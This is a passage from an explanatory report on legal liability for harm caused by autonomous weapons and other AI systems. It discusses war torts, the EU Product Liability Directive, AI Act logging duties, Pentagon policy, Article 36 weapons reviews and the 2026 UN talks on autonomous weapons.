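Crootof, who wanted people to blame the Pentagon and not AI for Minab, argued in a 2016 article that states should pay for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons even if nobody intended them. This would get around the problem of proving fault. Crootof calls such violations "war torts", borrowing from tort law, the part of civil law under which people compensate those they injure. In a 2022 version of the proposal, states would also pay civilians for injuries from *lawful* acts of war.

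Under the broader version, the families would have to prove that the dead were civilians, that the strike killed them, and which state carried it out. They would not need the test report or the threshold log, and the state could no longer rely on the honest mistake defence. Of the rules for war considered here, this is the only one under which somebody would definitely owe the families something.

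Space law provides a precedent outside war. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object is liable for damage the object causes on the ground, regardless of fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada could claim compensation without finding out which engineer had made a mistake. The Soviet Union later agreed to pay C$3 million.

Making an army pay compensation whether or not it was at fault could also encourage testing. Suppose farmland tests would cost an army $1 million and cut its rate of wrongful strikes from 6% to 2%. Over 1,000 strikes, that would prevent 40 wrongful ones. If each would have killed four people and the army owed $50,000 for each death, the tests would save it $8 million in compensation. At $5,000 for each death, they would save only $800,000, and an army that cared only about money would skip them. The incentive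 to test therefore depends on how much compensation is owed for each death, and so on who sets that amount.

No treaty creates war torts, and the states with the most autonomous weapons would presumably have the most to lose from one. Mako points out that victims who sue a foreign state today often lose because of state immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally cannot try another country. A war torts system would also need a reliable way to establish who had died, which took Airwars months for Minab. A payment would not identify who in the army had made the mistake, so families who wanted someone to explain the deaths might find it a poor substitute.

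Pacholska suggests a smaller change. If a fully autonomous weapon malfunctions despite passing its legal review and being used only in conditions the army had tested it for, it seems unfair to base the state's responsibility on the commander's wrongdoing. Lawyers could instead treat the weapon as an agent of the state and attribute its conduct to the state directly. No court has adopted this idea. It would protect commanders from unfair blame, but claimants would still have to prove that the attack breached a rule.

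### Presuming that a product was defective

European civil law does more than the law of war to help people who can't see inside a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The directive makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not negligent.

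Normally the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

There is a further presumption for cases in which disclosure isn't enough. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold:

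- proving them would be excessively difficult for the claimant, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity
- the claimant shows that the defect or the link is *likely*

According to the directive's preamble, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make the case hard to prove. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

Suppose a public hospital uses a commercial model to decide which patients a doctor sees first. The model gives a man with a serious infection a low score, and he dies in the waiting room. His family's expert gets access to the model and runs it on 100 similar records. It misses the infection in 30 of them, while comparable products miss about five. The expert can't explain why. Under the ordinary burden of proof the family might lose, but here a court could well find that a defect was likely and that proving it further would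 be excessively difficult. The manufacturer would then have to show that the model was not defective or had not caused the death.

This rule comes closest to assigning responsibility without looking inside the system, and it also addresses one of Matthias's arguments for a responsibility gap. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The maker of the self-adjusting lifts in Matthias's example could therefore not escape liability merely by saying that the lifts had changed their own settings. The maker might still argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but EU countries may keep or restrict this defence.

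The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. So the executive who missed a meeting because of Matthias's lifts would get nothing under the directive, and neither would a Dutch parent whose only loss was childcare benefit. Someone who developed diagnosed depression because of a faulty fraud detector might have a claim against the company that made it.

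The directive also makes the manufacturer liable, and in some cases importers or sellers, but not the agency that chose the product. In the hospital case, the family would receive compensation, but this would not establish whether managers had ignored a warning. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make it easier to prove fault by both users and makers of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

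It would do little for the families of the warehouse workers. They would have to persuade a European court to apply a consumer protection law to military software used abroad, and the software's maker would reply that the army had changed the threshold.

### Duties to keep the evidence

Other rules only require people to create records that could be used to assign responsibility. In the US, the Pentagon adopted its "Traceable" principle in 2020. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, repeats the principle and adds more specific duties. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions and retest it if its software changes. The weapon must have an interface that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve many kinds of autonomous weapon before development starts and again before soldiers receive them, though the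 deputy defence secretary can waive this requirement if there is an urgent military need.

These approvals should give an investigator the names of officials who accepted the risk, even if later records are missing. But the directive doesn't require a log of who approved each strike. It also applies only to weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover a program such as Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't fire weapons. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress, and it gives victims no right to sue.

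Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, binds the states that have joined the protocol. When they develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare, they must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

A good review of the warehouse model would have stated where the army meant to use it and what tests supported that use. If the review mentioned only deserts, an inquiry could ask who decided to use the model on farmland. However, Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its reviews, and Malik and colleagues report that no state has disclosed one for an AI-driven cyber tool. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only advises a commander is a means or method of warfare. An army that thinks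 such software is neither may never review it.

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit logging duty. High-risk AI systems, which include many used to decide on public benefits, must automatically record events while they run, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must also show who verified a match. For other high-risk systems, the Act doesn't explicitly require the logs to name the official who acted on the output.

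Agencies and suppliers must keep these logs for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. That may be too short, since in Michigan nine months passed between the agency's accusation against Grant Bauserman and its review of the information he had submitted. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would have had none left to check. The duty probably would not have covered Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI, like the American memorandum's, excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

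The duty isn't in force yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the army would not have had to keep its threshold log even if the duty had been in force.

A duty to keep records works best if breaking it has consequences. Under the Product Liability Directive, if a manufacturer withholds evidence, its product is presumed defective. The law of war has no clear equivalent. An army that loses its logs may be better off than one that keeps them, because the claimant must still prove that the mistake was unreasonable.

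### What the UN talks decided

A treaty on autonomous weapons could have changed this. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. Decisions there require consensus, so any state can block them.

By the end of 2025, the expert group leading the talks on autonomous weapons had provisionally agreed on many points. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft still open to change, affirms that states and individuals remain responsible because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under the draft, nobody may use an autonomous weapon if its effects can't be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. States should provide understandable interfaces and test weapons realistically, and they must have effective internal procedures for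 investigating possible violations.

The ban on weapons with unpredictable effects is the most useful of these when the trail is incomplete. If an army could not show that anyone could have anticipated what its weapon would do, the decision to use it would be the violation, and investigators would not need to explain the particular error. This resembles Filler's rule that an army must not use a system nobody can reliably understand. But the draft does not require anyone to keep logs, and it leaves investigations to the state whose forces are under suspicion.

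The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair told a preparatory meeting that the agreed elements included measures on responsibility and accountability, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Human Rights Watch took a similar view in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) but considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

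Governments met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start those negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

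Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the conference's last night, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

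The talks produced no new rule that a court could apply to a strike in 2026. Even a binding treaty might not cover the cases where responsibility has been hardest to trace. The 2025 draft covers only autonomous weapons, but a commander approved the strike in the warehouse case, and somebody approved the target at Minab.
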